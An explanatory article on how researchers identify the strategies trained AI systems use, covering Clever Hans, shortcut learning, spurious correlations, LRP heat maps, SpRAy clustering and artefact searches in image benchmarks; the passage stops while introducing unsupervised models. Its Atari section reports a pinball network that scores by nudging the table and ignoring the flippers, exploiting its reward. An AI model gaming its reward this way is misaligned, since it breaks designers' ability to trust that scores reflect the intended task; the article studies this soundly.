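# Measuring which strategies trained AI systems use, from shortcuts to elaborate solutions

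## How two systems can give the same answers by different strategies

Researchers usually judge a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system by its score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the points it wins in a game. They cannot tell from the score alone how the system arrived at its answers. One system may recognise horses in photographs by their shape, and another with the same score may rely on a caption that happens to accompany pictures of horses. A system's *strategy* is the information it uses on a task and how it turns that information into an answer or an action. Measuring strategies means finding out which ones a system uses and, where possible, quantifying how much it relies on each. Psychologists studying animals met the same problem long before learning machines existed, and their best-known case involved a horse.

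### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot. He appeared to add fractions, read German, name musical notes and work out dates. He could do much of this for other questioners when von Osten was away, so fraud seemed unlikely. Thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, investigated in September and found no tricks. They gave no opinion on whether Hans could think, but many people believed they had said he could.

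The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that October and November and described them in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907). He gave the horse the same kind of problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. He alternated between them so that fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the difference. Hans read numerals off cards correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the total.

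So Hans was getting his answers from people, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out how. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests (6%) where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests where he could. The cue was a movement of the head. After asking, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly without his noticing, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this explanation by making the movement on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and got 14.

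Incomplete controls could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. In an earlier series, the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which would have meant that the horse needed no visual signs. In a calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know them, but it emerged that the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four.

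Thousands of people had watched Hans answer correctly. More correct answers of the same kind could not have shown whether he was calculating or watching people's heads, because either strategy would have produced them. Animal behaviour researchers therefore built apparatus that minimises contact between experimenter and animal, as Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) recount in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers without proper controls for human cues were still getting through peer review.

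### Why a test score may not separate two rules

A trained model is a computer program with a large number of adjustable values. Its developers supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure gradually changes the values until the model's outputs match those answers. Nobody writes down the rule the model uses to sort pictures or answer questions. The developers hold back some examples, called the *test set*, to check that the model has not merely memorised the others, and people quote the model's score on this set. Usually the developers split a single collection at random into training and test examples, so a regularity that runs through the collection appears in both.

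Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show horses, and exactly those 100 have a photographer's tag in the corner. The training photographs follow the same pattern. A system could answer "horse" whenever a picture contains the shape of a horse, or whenever it contains a tag, and either rule would classify all 1,000 photographs correctly. Without the tags, the shape rule would still classify every photograph correctly. The tag rule would give "no horse" every time, so it would score 90% but miss all 100 horses.

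A model may also combine the two cues and answer "horse" if either is there. Removing the tags does nothing to expose this combined rule, because the shape of the horse is enough for it. Adding a tag to every picture does, as the scores show:

| Rule | Original pictures | Tags removed | Tag on every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tag | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Horse or tag | 100% | 100% | 10% |

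Two rules that agree on every picture a source can supply will get the same score on any test set from that source, however large. If they disagree on a small fraction *d* of the pictures, a random test set of *n* pictures contains at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *d* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this probability is about 63%, but on average the two scores would differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small a gap to attract attention.

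Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds, as Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined training procedures from fields including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. They found that a single procedure could produce many models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in the settings where people meant to use them. They call this *underspecification*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring it by counting the ways of fitting the data that lead to different predictions on data from elsewhere.

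Developers also face this problem before the final test, when they choose between versions of a model by comparing scores on another held-back portion of the data, the validation set. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation set often contains the same misleading patterns as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well the chosen version will do elsewhere.

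### Shortcuts, intended solutions and spurious correlations

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fail on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on held-back examples from the same source, which is called overfitting. A *shortcut* passes both tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the incidental regularity it relies on is absent. The *intended solution*, the strategy that the task's designers meant it to require, also works on such data. A model that gives right answers by relying on a shortcut is called a *Clever Hans predictor*.

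In one small demonstration, researchers trained a simple neural network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would give the right answer. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched category, which showed that it had learned the location rule. The people who drew the pictures preferred the shape rule, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it.

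Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. The behavioural neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins told one of them the story in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as data. Adapting the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals, Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its results. This is a sensible default, but it only sets the burden of proof. It doesn't establish how any particular model works, and people can disagree at length about what counts as an adequate explanation.

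A shortcut depends on a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the data but not in the task itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines this formally. Let *F*<sub>input</sub> be the set of features in the input, and *F*<sub>relevant</sub> the subset relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the right answer and an input feature outside *F*<sub>relevant</sub> is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter. The tag in the invented example always goes with horses, but the link is still spurious.

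Some links between a cue and a label come from how people collect data. For example, a photographer's signature might appear only on the pictures of waterbirds, even though no such link exists outside the dataset. Other links exist in the world. Waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds, so a model that classifies them by background will do well until someone gives it a photo of a landbird in front of a lake. If the designers instead want the model to classify birds by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird's features become the spurious cue, even though the images are the same. The data alone therefore can't determine which strategy is the shortcut, because that also depends on what task the designers intend.

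Researchers also use the word "spurious" in different senses. In statistics it means that a correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang began with 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to carry over to new data, a human would not have used it, or using it would do harm. These problems often occur together, but not always. Bell and Wang mention the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both and neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

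### Three scales in one "spectrum"

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a spectrum of behaviours "ranging from naive and short-sighted, to well-informed and strategic". The word "spectrum" suggests a line with shortcuts at one end and elaborate solutions at the other. The paper's main examples were an image classifier that relied on a tag, a pinball player that scored by nudging the table and a Breakout player that dug tunnels through the bricks. These are hard to place on one line because they differ in at least three respects.

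A strategy is more *valid* for a task the more it uses the information the designers consider relevant. It *generalises* more widely if it keeps working in a wider range of situations. It may also *plan ahead* by many steps, a few, or none.

Hans shows that these properties don't always occur together. His strategy was invalid for arithmetic, but it worked for sums, spelling, the calendar and music, and with some forty questioners, though reliably with only a few. It involved no planning, since Pfungst found that the horse never knew in advance which tap would be the last. The pinball player had to bring the ball close to a high-scoring switch before nudging would earn points, so its strategy involved steps in a particular order. That strategy is valid for collecting points in that program but not for playing pinball, because a real table tilts after a few hard shoves. It would also stop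 working if the game's makers changed the nudging threshold. A rule that recognises horses only by the outline of the head in profile is valid but narrow, while predicting the tides from the night sky is broad but invalid, at least for anyone who insists that a valid strategy must rely on causes.

It seems better to report a strategy's foresight, simplicity and validity separately than to combine them into a single figure for sophistication. A single figure depends on how much weight validity gets relative to foresight, and different weights will put the same systems in a different order. Foresight hardly applies to image classifiers, which give one answer per picture, with no later move that depends on it. Simplicity is a poor guide to validity, since a one-line rule may be exactly what the designers intended and an intricate rule may rely on a tag in the picture. Even on one scale, a strategy's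 position depends on the task and the range of new situations that count.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to identify a system's strategy. They compute *heat maps*, pictures that show how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They change the inputs, as Pfungst did with his blinders, and see whether the answers change. They write possible strategies as formulas and compare a model's behaviour with each, or they trace the computation inside the network. They can also study the explanations language models write for their own answers, though these may not match what produced the answers, and the recorded moves of systems that act in games or over long tasks. Lapuschkin and colleagues relied mainly on heat maps and a method for sorting large numbers of them into groups.

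## Grouping heat maps to find a model's strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two image classifiers and several neural networks that play Atari games. They computed a heat map for each decision, then sorted the maps with a procedure they named *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy). A small example can show the arithmetic of both steps, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

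### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heat maps come from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the layer above. The bottom layer receives the pixels, and the top layer gives a score for each category, such as "boat". LRP starts from one of these scores and divides it up, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its *relevance*.

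The division follows a conservation rule, so relevance neither appears nor disappears on the way down. If *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x* and *R*<sub>p</sub> is the relevance of pixel *p*, then

Σ<sub>p</sub> *R*<sub>p</sub> = *f*(*x*),

and the relevances in every layer in between have the same total. How much a neuron receives depends on how much it contributed. Let *z*<sub>ij</sub> be the contribution of a lower neuron *i* to a higher neuron *j*, usually the value of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. The lower neuron's relevance is then

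*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *z*<sub>kj</sub>) *R*<sub>j</sub>,

where *k* runs over all the neurons that feed into *j*. Suppose a neuron has relevance 5 and the two neurons below it contributed 2 and 3. They receive two fifths and three fifths of the relevance, which is 2 and 3. If the upper neuron's relevance were 10, they would receive 4 and 6. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it adds up its shares from all of them.

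When contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, the formula produces very large relevances. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the formula turns a relevance of 5 into 150 and −145. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule. One adds a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, so the relevances no longer add up exactly. Another divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with a fixed weight for each group. With weights of 2 and −1, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their image network, the two neurons in this example would receive 10 and −5, which still add up to 5. For the Atari networks they used weights of 1 and 0, so those maps contain only evidence in favour of an action.

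LRP differs from *sensitivity analysis*, an older method that measures how much a score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A pixel can contribute a lot to a score even if changing it slightly has little effect, so the two methods can produce quite different heat maps of the same decision.

### The tag in the horse pictures

The two image classifiers recognise twenty kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One calculates statistics of a picture's small patches, for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. A linear rule then turns this list of statistics, called a Fisher vector, into a score. The other is a deep (many-layered) neural network. It learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection, before its developers adapted it to the PASCAL categories.

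The usual measure on this benchmark is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Over all twenty categories, the network scored much higher, with 72.12% against 59.99%. For horses, it scored only slightly higher, with 81.60% against 80.45%.

In the heat maps for horses, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. But for some pictures, nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same group, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already found the tag by looking through heat maps. Nobody seems to have noticed it before then, although the benchmark had been in wide use for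 years.

A bright corner in a heat map suggests that the classifier relies on the tag, and an *intervention* can test this. An intervention deliberately changes an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they pasted the tag into the picture. Pfungst had used a similar intervention when he stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap.

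These demonstrations used individual pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the horse pictures in the test set into those with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. But only a fifth of the pictures had a tag, so the tag alone can't explain a score of 80%. Many of the other horse pictures came from jumping competitions, and in those the classifier's relevance was mostly on the hurdles.

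The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. Sails and hulls that hid some of the water received negative relevance. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier scored it strongly against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". For the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. This difference is hard to see from the average precisions for boats, which were 70.88% for the classifier and 77.20% for the network.

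To quantify how much the classifiers relied on surroundings, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that human annotators had drawn around the objects. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

*μ* = (mean relevance outside the box) / (mean relevance inside the box).

If relevance averages 0.2 for pixels outside and 0.1 for pixels inside, *μ* is 2. Lapuschkin and colleagues later calculated *μ* using only pixels with positive relevance. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network, and it was particularly high when the Fisher vector classifier identified boats and aeroplanes, which are surrounded by water and sky.

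One weakness of the ratio is that the box around a climbing aeroplane also contains a good deal of sky. A more basic limit is that *μ* can't distinguish between strategies that both put the relevance inside the box. For example, the Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep, but according to Bach and colleagues it was responding to the texture of the wool and largely ignoring the animal's shape, while the network used the outline. The network's average precision for sheep was 74.04%, against 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier.

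Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest reasons why the two systems differ. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate statistics for different parts of the picture, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place. The network had already learned to recognise zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them, for example by training the network without ImageNet.

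### How SpRAy sorts the maps

Someone who reads heat maps one by one needs a lot of time and may find only what they expect. Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a project page from one of the institutes involved, gives both problems as reasons for automating part of the work. SpRAy does so in these steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of interest, such as all the horse pictures in the test set.
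2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 squares and added up the relevance in each, so every picture became a list of 400 numbers.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. The number of these neighbours was the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Run *spectral clustering*, which looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
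5. Have a person inspect the groups.

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the mathematics behind the fourth step. Let *W* be a table, or matrix, whose entry *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between maps *i* and *j*. Let *D* be a matrix with the row sums of *W* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let *I* be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. The normalised Laplacian is

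*L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1/2</sup> *W* *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>.

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number *λ* for which some list of numbers *v*, not all zero, satisfies *Lv* = *λv*. *L* has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups with no links between them.

Take four heat maps. The first two are identical, with all their relevance on a tag, and the last two are identical, with all of it on a horse. Set the similarity to 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, and leave out links from a map to itself. Every row of *W* then adds up to 1, so *D* is the identity matrix and *L* is simply *I* − *W*:

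| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Map 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives zeros, so two eigenvalues are 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (2, −2, 0, 0), which is double the original list, and (0, 0, 1, −1) also doubles. The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue is called the *eigengap*, and its position indicates two clusters. The 1s in each list that gave zeros mark the members of one cluster.

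Real heat maps rarely fall into completely separate groups. In the example, suppose that each map also has some similarity to both maps in the other pair:

| Similarity between the pairs | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | after the second |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.33, 1.83, 1.83 | after the second |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | after the first |
| 1 | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | after the first |

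When maps in different pairs have a similarity of 0.1, only one eigenvalue is exactly zero, but the gap still indicates two clusters. At 0.5, the largest gap suggests a single cluster, even though maps in the same pair are still twice as similar as maps in different pairs. The same problem arises in the study, where two maps were either linked or not, and groups that overlapped more had more links between them. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with random numbers drawn around four centres, each two units from the next. The gap correctly indicated four groups when the numbers had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, but there was no clear gap at 0.8.

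### Four clusters of horse pictures

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, gaps appeared after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the clusters:

- recognising a horse and rider;
- recognising the tag in upright pictures;
- recognising hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping;
- recognising the tag in wide pictures.

The researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves and on the network's heat maps. In both cases, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests one connected group. The tag clusters appeared only when the researchers grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps, so similarities between the photographs alone did not produce them. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 squares gave much the same result as 20 × 20.

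Two of the four clusters involve the same tag, so they look like one strategy. They probably formed separately because shrinking upright and wide pictures to a common grid puts the tag in different squares. A single cluster can also contain more than one strategy. Heat maps show only where relevance lies, so if a classifier relied on coat texture in some pictures and on outline in others, its heat maps might well form only one cluster. The number of clusters is therefore a poor estimate of the number of strategies.

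The eigenvalues also helped in choosing which categories to examine. The second eigenvalue is small when the maps nearly split into separate groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the twenty categories by this eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Comparing the two classifiers' average precision would have led them instead to categories such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores differed most. The scores for horses, boats and aeroplanes were fairly close.

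Comparing scores can mislead even after a researcher has chosen a feature to examine. Both classifiers found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but the network's heat maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, so the scores alone don't establish that both classifiers used the hurdles as a cue. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's better results on these pictures to this pose. They report no test with the hurdles edited out, so the evidence here is weaker than for the tag.

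### The edges of the aeroplane pictures

The horse result was partly a rediscovery, since the group already knew about the tag. SpRAy also led them to a cue they had missed when they looked through heat maps for all twenty categories by hand. The network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, relied on this cue.

The network accepted only square images, so its developers had padded the shorter side of each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually added smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. The network's heat maps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between their smallest eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

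Lapuschkin and colleagues then replaced the repeated pixels with mirrored image content, a fixed sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. They also tried cropping pictures to a square with no padding. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, while sky blue lowered it less than cropping and much less than a random colour.

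Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the experiment on pictures without an aeroplane. Padding these with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, and raised it more in the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, padded at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, padded at the sides. This is consistent with the network having learned to associate aeroplanes with smooth bands above and below. The researchers warn that such a network might detect aeroplanes in camera images of an empty sky.

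The experiment measured changes in scores, not the number of wrong answers. The network also had a low outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that it did not depend mainly on the padding. It seems to have combined this shortcut with features of the aeroplanes, much like the invented "horse or tag" rule. A check that only removed the padding could therefore easily have missed the shortcut.

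### Pinball: ignoring the flippers

The Atari networks received the last four screens of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. For each possible action, a network estimated the total reward that would follow. The program chose the action with the highest estimate, except for one action in ten, which it chose at random. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to divide the highest estimate among the pixels of the screen.

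In *Video Pinball*, the network steered the ball by nudging the table. It first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned a bonus (a multiplier according to the study's main text, an extra ball according to its appendix). During this phase, the heat maps showed relevance on the ball, the pipe and a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left. The network then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly, adding to the score each time. The heat maps showed no relevance on the flippers at any stage.

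SpRAy sorted 941 moments from about 95 seconds of play into three main clusters. One covered the attempts to reach the pipe on the right, which took about 30% of the time. As with the tag, the other two clusters came from a single strategy. Both covered the scoring phase on the left, which took about half the time, and they differed in whether the ball was high or low.

Someone watching the game could also see that the network played by nudging. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, a viewer would need many more games to notice that the network ignored the flippers, while the heat maps made this clear from one. Their evidence for the pinball result is the heat maps and the observed play. They report no intervention like the one they used for the horse pictures, such as painting over the flippers to see whether the network chose different actions.

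### Breakout: from ball to paddle to tunnel

In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel at the side of the wall lets the ball through to the space above, where it can destroy many bricks before coming back down. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this game to follow how a strategy develops during training. They trained six networks from scratch for 200 rounds of 100,000 updates each and saved every network after each round.

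For a fair comparison, all the saved versions needed the same input. The researchers had a fully trained network play 2,000 frames, took 500 from the early part of the game and 500 from the late part, and gave these frames to every version. They then calculated the *relative relevance* of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

*r* = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object).

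If the ball's region covers 1% of the screen and receives 8% of the relevance, *r* is 8. If relevance were spread evenly over the screen, *r* would be 1 for every object. The tunnel region consisted of the cleared parts of the wall's leftmost and rightmost columns.

Averaged over the six runs, relevance on the ball rose first, and relevance on the paddle followed a few rounds later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise around round 40 or 50 and stayed roughly level after about round 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to how long each object takes to lead to a reward. The ball's movement indicates whether the score is about to change. The paddle matters because it keeps the ball in play for later points, and a tunnel takes many moves to produce a reward.

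Because all versions received the same frames, a network could assign relevance to a tunnel that it could not yet have dug. The measure records when the tunnel begins to affect the network's estimates of future reward. This effect appeared at about the time the networks began to dig tunnels in their own games, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together. Neither shows that the network has a plan, because it might have learned that a partly cleared column goes with high rewards, which would also put relevance on the tunnel.

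The order in which the objects gained relevance also depended on the network's design. A network with one fewer convolutional layer (these layers detect local patterns in an image) took about five rounds longer to assign relevance to the ball and paddle, but eventually assigned more to the tunnel. Another network, with all the convolutional layers but a simpler final stage, followed the ball and paddle very early. It never assigned much relevance to the tunnel, and it returned only three balls out of four.

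Lapuschkin and colleagues also varied how many past game situations a network kept in memory to train on. With 50,000, relevance moved to the tunnel earlier and more gradually, and it remained weaker. With five million, the change came later and more abruptly. They suggest that the large memory contained so many situations from early, poorly played games that the network needed many more rounds to get past them.

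They also tracked how decisive a network was by taking the difference between its highest and lowest estimates for the available actions and dividing it by the highest. After two rounds of training, this number fluctuated without a clear pattern. After 200 rounds, it was close to zero most of the time and rose sharply when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to move.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the relevance measurements with sensitivity analysis, the tunnel no longer appeared in the maps. The highest values were around the ball, because a shift in its position would have changed the estimates most. A researcher using only this method would have found no sign of the tunnel strategy in the maps.

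SpRAy found two or three clusters in 931 moments from one *Breakout* game. The largest covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and a clearly separate one covered the end, after the network had got the ball above the bricks. Clustering the screens instead of the heat maps produced many more small groups, which mostly followed time in the game.

The tunnel strategy worked very well, but the network couldn't always continue after losing a ball late in the game, when the player has to press "fire" to get a new one. With random actions switched off, the network chose to move right although the paddle was already at the edge. Nothing on the screen changed, so it kept making the same choice and the game stalled. In normal play, one of the random actions eventually restarted the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network had seen too few nearly cleared walls in training.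 The strategy took many moves to carry out but did not extend to this unfamiliar situation, so it would rank high for foresight and much lower for generalisation.

### What the computer found and what people decided

Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy "semi-automated" in their summary, but they also write that it summarised the horse strategies "without any human interaction". "Semi-automated" is more accurate, because although the computer produced the heat maps, links, eigenvalues and groups, people chose the categories and settings, judged which gaps were worth following up and looked at the pictures in each cluster.

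People also named the clusters. Each cluster is a set of similar maps without a label such as "copyright tag" or "hurdle", so someone has to notice that the bright spots lie in the same corner, look at the photographs and recognise what is there. That person can mistake a feature that tends to appear alongside the one the classifier uses for the one it uses, so the interpretations had to be tested with the edited horse pictures and the changed padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed those tests and interpreted the results themselves.

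People also judged whether each strategy was valid, which depends on the intended task. If the task were to find all the pictures from one website, the tag would be a good cue, but the heat maps and clusters would be the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues make a similar point about the games, where the networks did what their training rewarded.

The Singapore University of Technology and Design, where one of the researchers worked, made a larger claim in its press release *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019). It said that a technology for "automatized analysis and quantification" had revealed a range from naive behaviour through cheating to elaborate strategies. This range is easily confused with the spectrum in Spectral Relevance Analysis, which is a list of eigenvalues that indicate how cleanly a set of heat maps divides into groups. The researchers themselves arranged the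 classifier, the pinball player and the *Breakout* player from naive to strategic, using what they knew about photographs and games.

The study's other numbers don't provide such a scale either, because none of them measures validity or foresight. The outside-inside ratio and the relative relevance show where relevance lies, and the changes in score after an edit show how strongly a cue affects an output. The authors only briefly discuss what such an arrangement might imply about intelligence.

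SpRAy's clearest success is more limited and more practical, because it directed people to a small cluster of aeroplane maps they had overlooked. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research group later used it to look for similar problems in larger collections, including ImageNet. But the aeroplane cluster showed only relevance along the top and bottom edges. Someone had to know how the group had prepared the pictures to recognise those edges as padding.

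## How reliable heat maps are as evidence of strategy

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to twenty categories of photographs, few enough for people to compare the eigenvalues by eye. Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and over a million pictures. At that scale they needed a number to decide which categories to examine.

### Scoring a thousand categories for artefacts

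They looked for *artefacts*, incidental features such as watermarks that appear mostly in one category. SpRAy's clustering step gives each heat map a short list of numbers, taken from the eigenvectors, and sorts a category's maps into groups. A technique called Fisher discriminant analysis then compares the distance between the groups with the spread inside them. With one number per map, and leaving out a normalisation step, the comparison is the ratio

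Σ<sub>k</sub> (*μ*<sub>k</sub> − *μ*)² / Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i in k</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>k</sub>)²,

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number for map *i*, *μ*<sub>k</sub> is the mean of group *k* and *μ* is the mean of all the maps. If one group contains the values 0 and 1 and the other 9 and 10, the ratio is 40.5. If the groups are 0 and 4, and 6 and 10, it is about 1.1. The category's score, *τ*, is the average separability over several ways of clustering its maps.

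To check the score, the researchers inspected the 20 categories with the highest *τ*, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged by eye whether each contained a likely artefact, then compared these judgements with the ranking using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen category judged to contain an artefact scores higher than a randomly chosen one judged not to. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was high among the top 20 categories and close to chance in the other two sets, and even some of the lowest-scoring categories contained artefacts. A high *τ* is therefore a good reason to look at a category, but a low one doesn't rule out artefacts. The researchers call their judgements subjective. They also judged only the pictures, which can contain a watermark that the network doesn't use.

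The clusters revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes and Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. In one cluster for "stole", a kind of shawl, the heat maps strongly highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. "Laptop" had a very high score because many of its pictures were near copies of one another. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks and the cluster of bare male torsos ranked third out of 32, so a program that reported the most distinct cluster as the shortcut would have been wrong.

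### Which artefacts mattered to the network

Anders and colleagues then used retraining to test some of these cues. They pasted an artefact into training pictures of other categories, so that it no longer indicated one category, and continued training the network on the altered pictures. They also continued training a comparison copy on the original pictures. They then put the artefact into every test picture. If the original network relied on the artefact, the comparison copy should lose accuracy, and the network trained on the altered pictures should lose less.

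This happened clearly with the Chinese characters and with a pattern of puzzle pieces in the "jigsaw puzzle" category. When every picture had the puzzle pattern, the comparison copy's accuracy collapsed, while the retrained copy got about half of the pictures right. It's debatable whether this cue is a shortcut, since interlocking pieces are arguably what makes something a jigsaw puzzle. The mannequin heads had a slight effect, and the garbage-truck watermark had hardly any. The watermark result surprised the researchers, because its cluster was well separated and the heat maps marked the watermark as highly relevant.

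The heat maps for garbage trucks may be right, since the watermark may have raised the score for "garbage truck" without often changing the top category. But no one could tell from the maps that the Chinese characters would matter much more than this watermark. Heat maps can suggest which cues to test, but they are a poor guide to how many answers depend on each cue.

### Models trained without labels

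Many current systems start from a model trained on pictures without category labels. Developers then train a small classifier on top of it, often with few examples. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines such models for shortcuts, which can carry over to every classifier built on them.

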